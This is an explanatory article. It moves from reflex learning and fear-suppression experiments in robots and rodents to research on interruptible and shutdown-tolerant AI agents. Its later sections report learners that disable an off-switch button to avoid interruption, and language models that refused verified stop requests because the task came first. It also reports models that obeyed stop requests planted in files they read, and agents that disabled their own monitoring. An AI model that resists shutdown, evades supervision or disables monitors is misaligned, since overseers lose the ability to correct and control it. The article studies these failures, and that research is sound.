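Learning then stops by itself. With no collision signal, the output is ρ₁*u*₁, so the weight changes in proportion to *u*₁ × d*u*₁/d*t*, which is half the rate of change of *u*₁². Because *u*₁ starts and ends at zero, the weight's increases and decreases cancel. Porr and Wörgötter prove this for one early signal and use simulations for several.

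The real robot learned to avoid collisions, and its weights settled as the theory predicted. *Sequence-learning in a self-referential closed-loop behavioural system* points out that the robot learned this without rewards or any other outside intervention. The collision signal played the role that a prediction error plays in reinforcement learning. The learning rule can also change the reflex's own weight, but normally only slightly, so the reflex remains available.

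The warning has to come at the right time. If both filters are the same, the first change in the weight is proportional to sin(*bT*)*e*^(−*aT*), where *T* is how far the warning precedes the collision, *a* is how quickly the trace fades and *b* is how quickly it oscillates. With one of Porr and Wörgötter's settings, learning is fastest when the warning comes about 19 time steps before the collision, and no learning happens when it comes about 58 steps before. Using several filters makes the robot much less sensitive to the exact delay.

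### Distributed adaptive control

Distributed adaptive control, the robot design from the 1990s mentioned earlier, puts the same idea into a larger architecture. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, describe three layers of control above the body itself:

- The reactive layer contains built-in reflexes, such as turning away after a collision.
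- The adaptive layer learns which sights and sounds come before the events that trigger those reflexes.
- The contextual layer remembers sequences of sensations and actions that ended in reward or punishment.

When a robot hits a wall, the reactive layer turns it away and marks the event as bad. The adaptive layer links both the turn and this negative value to whatever the robot's distance sensors were detecting. After enough collisions, sensing a wall at a distance makes the robot turn. This Pavlovian conditioning works only over intervals of up to about a second. To use earlier warnings, the robot needs the contextual layer, which chooses actions from memory when the two lower layers produce only weak outputs.

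A robot that learns to turn away early no longer sees walls close up, so its later experience is biased towards open space. Verschure and colleagues call this behavioural feedback, and argue that the adaptive layer must learn from its prediction errors to counteract it. Researchers can study this effect more easily in robots than in animals because they can fully observe a robot's perception and behaviour, as Verschure's *Environmentally mediated synergy between perception and behaviour in mobile robots* explains.

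### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Forestalling a reflex works well when the danger is real, the warning is reliable and acting early has few drawbacks. But if someone replaces the wall with a curtain that the robot could safely push through, the range finders detect the curtain and the robot still turns away. Since it never touches the curtain, it gets no evidence that the danger has gone, and under Porr and Wörgötter's rule its weights stay the same.

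The robot copes better with a new danger. If it hits a glass door that its range finders can't detect, the reflex backs it away and learning can resume. The reflex therefore corrects the robot when it avoids too little, but not when it avoids too much.

Animals can unlearn avoidance, though it may persist for a while. *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum* describes a task in which rats avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform when they hear a tone. They can't collect sugar pellets while on the platform, so a rat that keeps stepping onto it after the shocks have ended misses food without avoiding any shock. When researchers inactivated the infralimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, before training rats that the tone was safe, the rats later remembered less of that training.

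### Moving instead of freezing

In both models, the learned response is much like the built-in one but comes earlier. Pulling back from a hot surface sooner prevents the burn, but freezing sooner, as a rat does when it hears a tone, doesn't prevent the shock.

The standard test of this problem is the shuttle box, in which a rat can avoid a shock by crossing to the other side during a warning tone. According to *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, rats mostly freeze early in training and gradually learn to cross instead. Freezing is a species-specific defence reaction, so the rat has to suppress a built-in response to a danger that is still real.

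Researchers tested which parts of the brain let rats suppress freezing and avoid shocks by giving them 30 trials a day for five days. Eight rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex froze more and avoided fewer shocks than eight rats that had sham surgery. Damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, which drives freezing, had the opposite effects, but mainly on the first day. Rats with infralimbic damage also had more active neurons in the central nucleus after hearing the tone. These results suggest that the infralimbic cortex normally restrains the amygdala. The cortex's output is excitatory, so it probably does this through inhibitory neurons between the two.

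Temporarily switching off the infralimbic cortex with a drug before the first session impaired the rats' avoidance throughout the five days. Doing so before the fifth session increased freezing and reduced avoidance that day, but the effect did not last. The rats had therefore kept the tendency to freeze and still needed the infralimbic cortex to suppress it.

Rats that had learned to avoid the shock also froze less at the tone in a different box, where they could not cross to safety. Switching off the infralimbic cortex brought the freezing back there too. Suppressing freezing in such a place could be dangerous if staying still were the best defence.

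The amygdala seems to matter most for rats that have trouble suppressing their fear. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* reports that damaging the amygdala's central nucleus let rats that froze excessively avoid shocks, but made no difference to rats that already avoided them well.

However, the prefrontal cortex does more than inhibit the amygdala, and its regions have different roles. In the platform task, inactivating the prelimbic cortex impaired learned avoidance, but inactivating the neighbouring infralimbic cortex did not. In the shuttle box, damage to the prelimbic cortex before training had no effect. Ma and colleagues found that in mice the prelimbic cortex influences avoidance largely through the thalamic reticular nucleus, a sheet of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus.

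### Learning to ignore a looming shadow

A mouse that flees to shelter from a harmless shadow doesn't find out that staying would have been safe. This may be why mice with access to a shelter often keep fleeing for several sessions. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, sped up learning by blocking the way to the shelter. They showed mice expanding dark discs with increasing contrast, then removed the barrier and showed discs at full contrast. The mice usually no longer fled.

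To find out which parts of the brain were responsible, Mederos and colleagues used light to silence specific areas or connections. They focused on a group of higher visual areas, which lie behind and to the side of the primary visual cortex, and on the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a deeper structure of mostly inhibitory neurons.

| What the researchers silenced | When | Did the mice flee in the test? |
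|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas | During training | Yes |
| Higher visual areas | After training | Rarely |
| Connection from higher visual areas to the vLGN | During training | Yes |
| Connection from higher visual areas to the superior colliculus | During training | Rarely |
| Connection from primary visual cortex to the vLGN | During training | Rarely |
| vLGN | After training | Yes, while it was silent |

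The mice needed the higher visual areas to learn, but not to use what they had learned. The memory must therefore be stored elsewhere, and the last row of the table suggests that it is in the vLGN. The mice went back to not fleeing as soon as the researchers turned off the light, so the silencing had not simply left them frightened.

This test has a weakness, because the vLGN also helps set the ordinary threshold for escape. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* showed that suppressing the vLGN makes even untrained mice flee more readily. Mederos and colleagues therefore tested the vLGN neurons that receive input from the higher visual areas. Destroying these neurons before training impaired learning, and activating them in untrained mice stopped the mice from fleeing. Destroying the larger group with input from the primary visual cortex before training did not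 impair learning.

In recordings, most of the vLGN neurons excited by the higher visual areas responded more strongly to the disc after learning. Movement is unlikely to explain the change, because the researchers measured only the first 0.3 seconds of each response and the mice took about 1.7 seconds on average to start running.

The neurons became more responsive because they received less inhibition. During learning, the vLGN releases endocannabinoids, signalling molecules that reduce the release of an inhibitory transmitter onto these neurons. Blocking this process in the vLGN prevented learning without changing how untrained mice responded to the disc. A drug that imitated endocannabinoids lastingly reduced escapes without training.

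This is strong evidence that the vLGN stores an important part of the memory, though Mederos and colleagues expect other areas to contribute. Learning strengthens an inhibitory signal to the escape circuit and can leave the circuit itself intact.

### Suppression or erasure

The shuttle-box and vLGN experiments support the view that learning suppresses a response rather than erasing it, since the old response returned as soon as the researchers silenced the relevant brain area. If learning had erased the response, the animals would have had to acquire it again.

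*Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (Conway, Autore and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are harder to classify. The team repeatedly showed mice looming discs over six days, without harming the mice, until the discs no longer caused significant freezing or sheltering. When mice unlearn their fear of a tone, it often returns after a few weeks or in a new place. Their fear of the discs did not return in a new place or even after three weeks.

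The reflex appears to have been erased, but lasting inhibition would produce the same behaviour. Silencing the vLGN in these mice after three weeks would help distinguish the two.

Conway and colleagues then gave the mice a single session of discs paired with shocks. The next day the mice froze at the disc again but did not run for shelter. Shocks alone did not have this effect. Pairing shocks with a disc that darkened without expanding, which had never frightened the mice, did not make them afraid of it. The researchers conclude that some memory of the original fear survived and made it easier to relearn. But the darkening disc may also have been a weaker signal, so the comparison doesn't settle whether they are right.

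Brain activity also differed somewhat between the original fear and the fear that returned. The combined activity of neurons in the deep superior colliculus and the dorsal periaqueductal gray had fallen during training, and it stayed low when the mice started freezing again, apart from a possible partial recovery in the first few seconds. Another measure, based on a protein that active neurons produce, showed that overall activity recovered, but not in the midbrain cells that had first responded to the disc.

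Conway and colleagues also labelled cells in the ventral hippocampus that were active when the mice first saw the disc. Silencing these cells did not affect the original freezing, but it prevented the freezing that returned after the shocks. The later freezing therefore depended on a learned memory, though an observer could mistake it for the original reflex.

### Frontal theta and Pavlovian bias

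People also seem to override some built-in responses without losing them. *Frontal Theta Overrides Pavlovian Learning Biases* (Cavanagh, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2013) tested 34 people on a go/no-go task like the one described earlier, with their brain activity recorded by EEG. People chose correctly 88% of the time when they had to press a button to win money, but 48% of the time when they had to hold back to win. When they were trying to avoid losses, they chose correctly 68% of the time, whether they had to press or hold back.

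The researchers measured theta rhythms over the frontal cortex between 175 and 350 milliseconds after each picture appeared. In some people, these rhythms were stronger when the right action conflicted with the Pavlovian response than when the two agreed. The larger this difference, the less Pavlovian bias the person showed, with a correlation of −0.55.

Theta also varied from trial to trial in the same person. To test whether this mattered, Cavanagh and colleagues added it to a model of people's choices. On trials with a conflict, the score for pressing was:

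*Q*(press) + *b* + (π + κθ)*V*

This model extends the earlier go/no-go model by adding κθ to the usual Pavlovian influence, π, where θ is the strength of the theta rhythm on that trial. The average fitted values were 0.77 for π and −0.67 for κ. With θ on a scale from 0 to 1, the Pavlovian influence falls from about 0.64 when θ is 0.2 to about 0.17 when θ is 0.9. This model fitted better than versions in which theta strengthened the learned action values or shifted the balance between the two systems.

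After the task, people saw the pictures in pairs and chose the more rewarding one. Those who had learned to hold back for a reward still preferred the pictures that had required pressing, much like those who had not learned. Cavanagh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the good learners had overridden the bias rather than lost it. The evidence is indirect because choosing between pictures differs from pressing a button, and with about 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

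The EEG results are also correlations, so they don't show that theta itself suppresses anything. The electrical stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex mentioned earlier is more direct evidence. Vahedi and colleagues report that it reduced the bias.

Control over the outcome may affect whether people use this ability. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people intermittently lost control over their rewards and punishments. The usual relationship between theta and Pavlovian bias appeared only in the group that kept control, though comparing the groups directly gave little evidence that they differed. This would fit the shuttle-box results, in which rats stopped freezing as they gained control over the shock.

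### When a harmless cue becomes dangerous

Suppressing a reflex is useful when its trigger is usually harmless or the built-in response is wrong. A mouse that lives under swaying branches wastes time and energy if it runs from every shadow. But if hawks move into the area, a mouse that has learned to ignore shadows may not run from the first attack.

Since missing a predator does far more harm than a false alarm, an animal should need more evidence to suppress a defence than to acquire one. Suppose it estimates the chance that a shadow is dangerous as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* harmless shadows and no attacks. If it should flee whenever the risk is above 1%, as in the earlier example of the lion, it needs to see 98 harmless shadows before it should stay put. A single attack, if the animal survives it, then raises the estimate to about 2%, so it should flee again.

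The mice in Conway and colleagues' experiment relearned their fear quickly, but only after receiving shocks, which they could survive. Even then they froze instead of running for shelter, and freezing would give them little protection from a hawk that had already seen them.

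## When a learning agent gains by avoiding the override

A mouse that learns to ignore shadows changes how its own escape circuit responds to them. An artificial agent usually can't change its override, but it may learn to avoid places where the override acts, or to turn the override off if it can reach a switch.

A learning agent gains by avoiding the override only if overrides reduce its reward, for example by interrupting rewarded behavior. When a filter prevents a crash that would have reduced reward more than the interruption does, the agent does better with the filter and may come to depend on it.

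*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If we count only these rewards, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The person meant only to rescue the robot, but the rescues made sorting the more rewarding job.

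Suppose an override happens with probability *p* and costs the agent *L*, while avoiding it costs *c*. An agent that maximises its total reward gains by avoiding the override when:

*c* < *pL*

For the robot, *c* is 0.4 (the difference between the two jobs) and *pL* is 0.5.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though no one will ever interrupt it again. It still has to obey interruptions when they come. They write the behaviour of an interruptible agent as a mixture of two policies:

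P(*a* | *s*) = θ*I*(*s*) π_INT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) π(*a* | *s*)

Here π is the learned policy, π_INT is the policy the override imposes, and the trigger *I*(*s*) is the chance of an interruption signal in state *s*. The agent obeys that signal with probability θ. The definition requires π to approach the best policy for a world without interruptions, even as θ rises to 1.

Their proof uses an agent with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state. There, the agent can receive 1 again, but an interruption can force it to take an action that gives no reward.

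| Behaviour | Long-run value |
|---|---:|
| Always choose *a*, no interruptions | 2 |
| Always choose *b* | 1.8 |
| Always choose *a*, interrupted at least half the time | at most 1.75 |

An agent that takes the interruptions into account will stay in the first state, where they never happen, whereas a safely interruptible agent will choose *a* despite the loss.

Q-learning produces the safely interruptible behaviour and Sarsa does not, because they value the next state differently. Q-learning uses the value of the best action there, max *Q(s′,a′)*, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes, *Q(s′,a′)*.

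When an interruption forces the bad action in the second state, Q-learning lowers only that action's value. The best action there keeps its full value, so choosing *a* in the first state is worth 2 and choosing *b* once is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate. This lowers the value of *a* to 1.75 or less, so Sarsa learns to choose *b*. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe Sarsa, a variant that draws the next action in its update, *a′*, from the agent's own policy even when the override forced a different action.

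The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rates for each action must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so that learning slows down but doesn't stop too early. The policy must eventually choose the action with the highest value, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.

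The last condition is a problem for a danger reflex. Orseau and Armstrong meet it by letting the agent ignore some interruptions, with θ = 1 − *c′*/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a state. If *c′* is 1, the agent ignores 10% of interruptions on its hundredth visit and 1% on its ten-thousandth. That may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for one at the edge of a cliff. A reflex that works every time prevents the agent from learning where the blocked action leads, so the agent's estimate of that action's value stays where the designer set it. If that estimate is high, the policy may keep proposing the step over the edge indefinitely.

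Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once. Neither proof covers methods that adjust a policy directly, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all such methods could be made safe in this way.

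### Actions that something else changes

An interruption is one of many things that can come between a policy and its effect. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put them all into one model. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's action comes from its policy, π(*a* | *s*). In a modified-action Markov decision process, it comes from:

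*P*_A(*a* | π, *s*)

This function can describe a safety filter, a human supervisor, a worn motor or random noise. Its input is the whole policy, not just the proposed action, so it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the policy would do in other situations before letting it act.

Sarsa has two natural versions in this model, depending on where the next action *a′* comes from:

| Method | Estimate of the next state's value | Effect of overrides on the policy |
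|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | max *Q(s′,a′)* | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | *Q(s′,a′)*, with *a′* from π | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | *Q(s′,a′)*, with *a′* from *P*_A | Avoids states where overrides are costly |

Q-learning aims at the solution of this equation, where E is the average over possible next states:

*Q(s,a)* = *R(s,a)* + γ E[max *Q(s′,a′)*]

The equation does not contain *P*_A, so its solution is the same with any override or none, and the resulting policy is optimal for a world without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that Virtual Sarsa reaches the same policy. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. That explanation is incomplete, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

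Empirical Sarsa averages over the actions that *P*_A produces in the next state. If an override there reduces the agent's return, the state loses value and the agent avoids it. But the agent chooses its current action by taking the one with the highest *Q*, without accounting for a possible override of that action.

Direct reward maximisation works differently. An evolution strategy, for example, tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that earn the most:

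*J*(π) = E[*R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + … | π]

If a learning agent maximizes total reward and makes no assumption about how its proposals become actions, any change that raises the total counts as an improvement. The agent can then have an incentive to move to states where overrides are rarer, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also have an incentive to change its proposals so that the override leads to a better result, which they call an adversarial policy incentive.

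One test involved a single decision, so there was no later state to avoid and only a change in the proposals could help. The three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged a reward of −0.46. The evolution strategy proposed the worst action 65% of the time and the best one 2% of the time, and averaged 0.55.

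Q-learning converges in this model if the agent experiences every action in every state infinitely often, with suitable learning rates. Only executed actions count, so a policy that occasionally proposes random actions may still fail to meet this condition if something keeps replacing them. Virtual Sarsa also requires its policy to become greedy, always picking the action with the highest value.

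Empirical Sarsa also requires that a stable solution exist. Langlois and Everitt construct a case without one, in which an override replaces action 3 with a bad action only if the policy always chooses action 3. At any lower probability, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 and the best alternative is worth 2, so the agent should choose action 3 more often. Once it always does, the override takes effect and the value of action 3 drops to −0.8, so no policy is the best response to the action values it produces.

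### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues built two small grid worlds that give a learner opposite incentives. The learner loses 1 point per move and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In the first example, the way to the goal runs through a corridor where a supervisor has to stop the agent half the time. An interrupted agent stays where it is and loses one point per step until the episode ends. A button off the main route disables the interruptions. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone.

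Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the button route takes 11. Without discounting, the direct route returns 43 if the agent isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, which averages −28.5 when the two are equally likely. The button route always returns 39, so a learner that counts interruptions gains an average of 67.5 points by pressing the button. Q-learning doesn't count them, so it values the direct route at 43 and learns to take it.

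In the second world, a flask of whisky stands on the way to some gold. Drinking it earns 5 points but makes most of the agent's later actions random. Here the designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on both worlds, using a smaller grid for the whisky world. Drinking the whisky replaced 90% of the agent's actions with random ones that mostly led away from the gold. After drinking, an agent trying to go right would move right on 19% of its steps and left on 36%.

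| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both worlds. Q-learning drank for the same reason it left the switch alone. It valued the state after drinking by the best action available there, walking straight to the gold, and ignored how rarely it would manage to do so. If the straight route takes 3 steps and the detour 5, a Q-learner drinks because it values drinking at 52 points and the detour at 45.

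The results fit the theory, although the off-switch test departed from the conditions of the proofs. Langlois and Everitt used a fixed learning rate because the decreasing rate in the proofs made learning extremely slow. They attribute late fluctuations in individual runs of Virtual Sarsa to this fixed rate. Some runs moved between leaving the switch alone and disabling it. They also added a cell in which the agent was always interrupted, so it could never try any other action there.

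An agent that ignores overrides can also keep losing reward that it could earn by behaving as its supervisor wants. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the supervisor kept catching a Q-learning agent taking the forbidden action, so the agent earned close to −3 an episode when an honest policy would have earned about 2. Learning agents in another of their tests, and in earlier work they cite, got around their supervision instead. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's failure arguably better than getting around supervision, because it makes the flaw in the reward function obvious.

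### Where to record the action

A learning rule treats an off switch and a flask of whisky the same way, because each replaces the action the policy chose. But the designer wants the agent to avoid the whisky, which does damage, and not to work against the supervisor's interruptions, which are legitimate.

The designer controls whether the learner treats the modification as part of the world by choosing which action to record. Suppose the agent has drunk the whisky and proposes to go right but goes left. If the designer records "left", the agent learns that going left leads left and that going right would still have worked. If the designer records "right", it learns that going right has become unreliable. Every other proposed action is unreliable too, so the state after drinking loses value and Q-learning avoids the flask. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the proposed action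 makes the modification part of the world, which Q-learning does respond to.

The choice of which move to record can also undo the off-switch result. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning, and it left the button alone, as the theory predicts. It did so only because they had changed their program slightly to record the move that the interruption forced on the agent instead of the move the agent had proposed.

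An algorithm could therefore behave well in both worlds if its designer recorded executed actions for the off switch and proposed actions for the whisky. In a robot where commands pass from the policy through the override to the motors, one recording point might work for both. If the engineer records the command that leaves the override, the learner will ignore the override's corrections but still detect a worn motor that fails to carry out the command. This wouldn't help with damage to the policy, because the policy comes before the recording point.

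Langlois and Everitt add that a designer can treat a modification as part of the world only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state and not in other states. A supervisor who first checks the policy's behaviour in other states doesn't meet this condition, because the same proposal in the same state can then have different results for different policies.

### Deep networks and drones

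The proofs apply to tables with a separate entry for each action in each state. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so a correction in one state can change its estimates in others, and the proofs don't cover this case.

The early evidence from deep networks is mixed. Besides Rainbow, Leike and colleagues trained A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly, and it learned to press the button. They trained 20 copies of each agent for a million steps and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. They also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that lets the agent learn from several rewards in a row. With the feature on and set to three rewards, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards already included the effect of the random actions. A setting that engineers normally choose to speed up learning may thus make a network built on Q-learning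 stop ignoring modifications.

Conrad and colleagues extended the modified-action model to their interrupted drones, whose policies have a memory. Their training method masks the overridden proposals, but like Empirical Sarsa, it still includes what happened during the override in its estimates of future reward. Training could therefore discourage an earlier action that led to an override that reduced reward. Because the overrides came at random times, the drones could not avoid them. If a particular place or manoeuvre had triggered them, the drones might have learned to avoid it.

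The definition of safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions in the long run, so it misses another problem seen in the drones. An override can disturb the memory of a drone that has finished learning, and Conrad and colleagues found that the disturbance can sustain itself. The altered memory changes the drone's commands, which change what the drone sees, and what it sees goes back into its memory.

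Another approach leaves the override visible to the learner and changes what the agent prefers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep reinforcement learning agents in grid worlds to prefer one history over another only when both are the same length. Such an agent should pursue its task well for however long it runs, without tending to lengthen or shorten the run. The agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality about length.

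An agent that is neutral about how long an episode lasts has one less reason to resist being permanently switched off. This neutrality would help less with a reflex that brakes a robot for two seconds and then returns control, since the episode may last just as long with the override as without it. The agent could still prefer the uninterrupted episode.

### Language models that receive a stop request

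Most tests with language models use requests to stop, which a model can refuse, whereas a hardwired shutdown would end the process whatever the model replied. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of unfinished software work and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from the authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

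Failure rates varied widely between models. On the second set of tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time, while Fable 5 always complied. Doubt about who had sent the request explains some of the failures. When Fable 5 had no way to check, it failed to comply 23.0% of the time on those same tasks. But in the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models then explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished.

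These reasons sound like the off-switch calculation, in which an agent that stops loses a reward it was about to collect. The experiment can't establish that the models made this calculation, because they were not learning during the test and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. It also doesn't show which part of their earlier training produced the refusals.

Models can also stop in response to unauthorised requests. Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in files that the models read during a task, and the models had no way to check them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 requests, and Qwen stopped for none. Gemini was also among the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests.

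ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two cases in which agents weakened the systems used to monitor them. Monitors differ from reflexes because they report on an agent's actions without replacing them.
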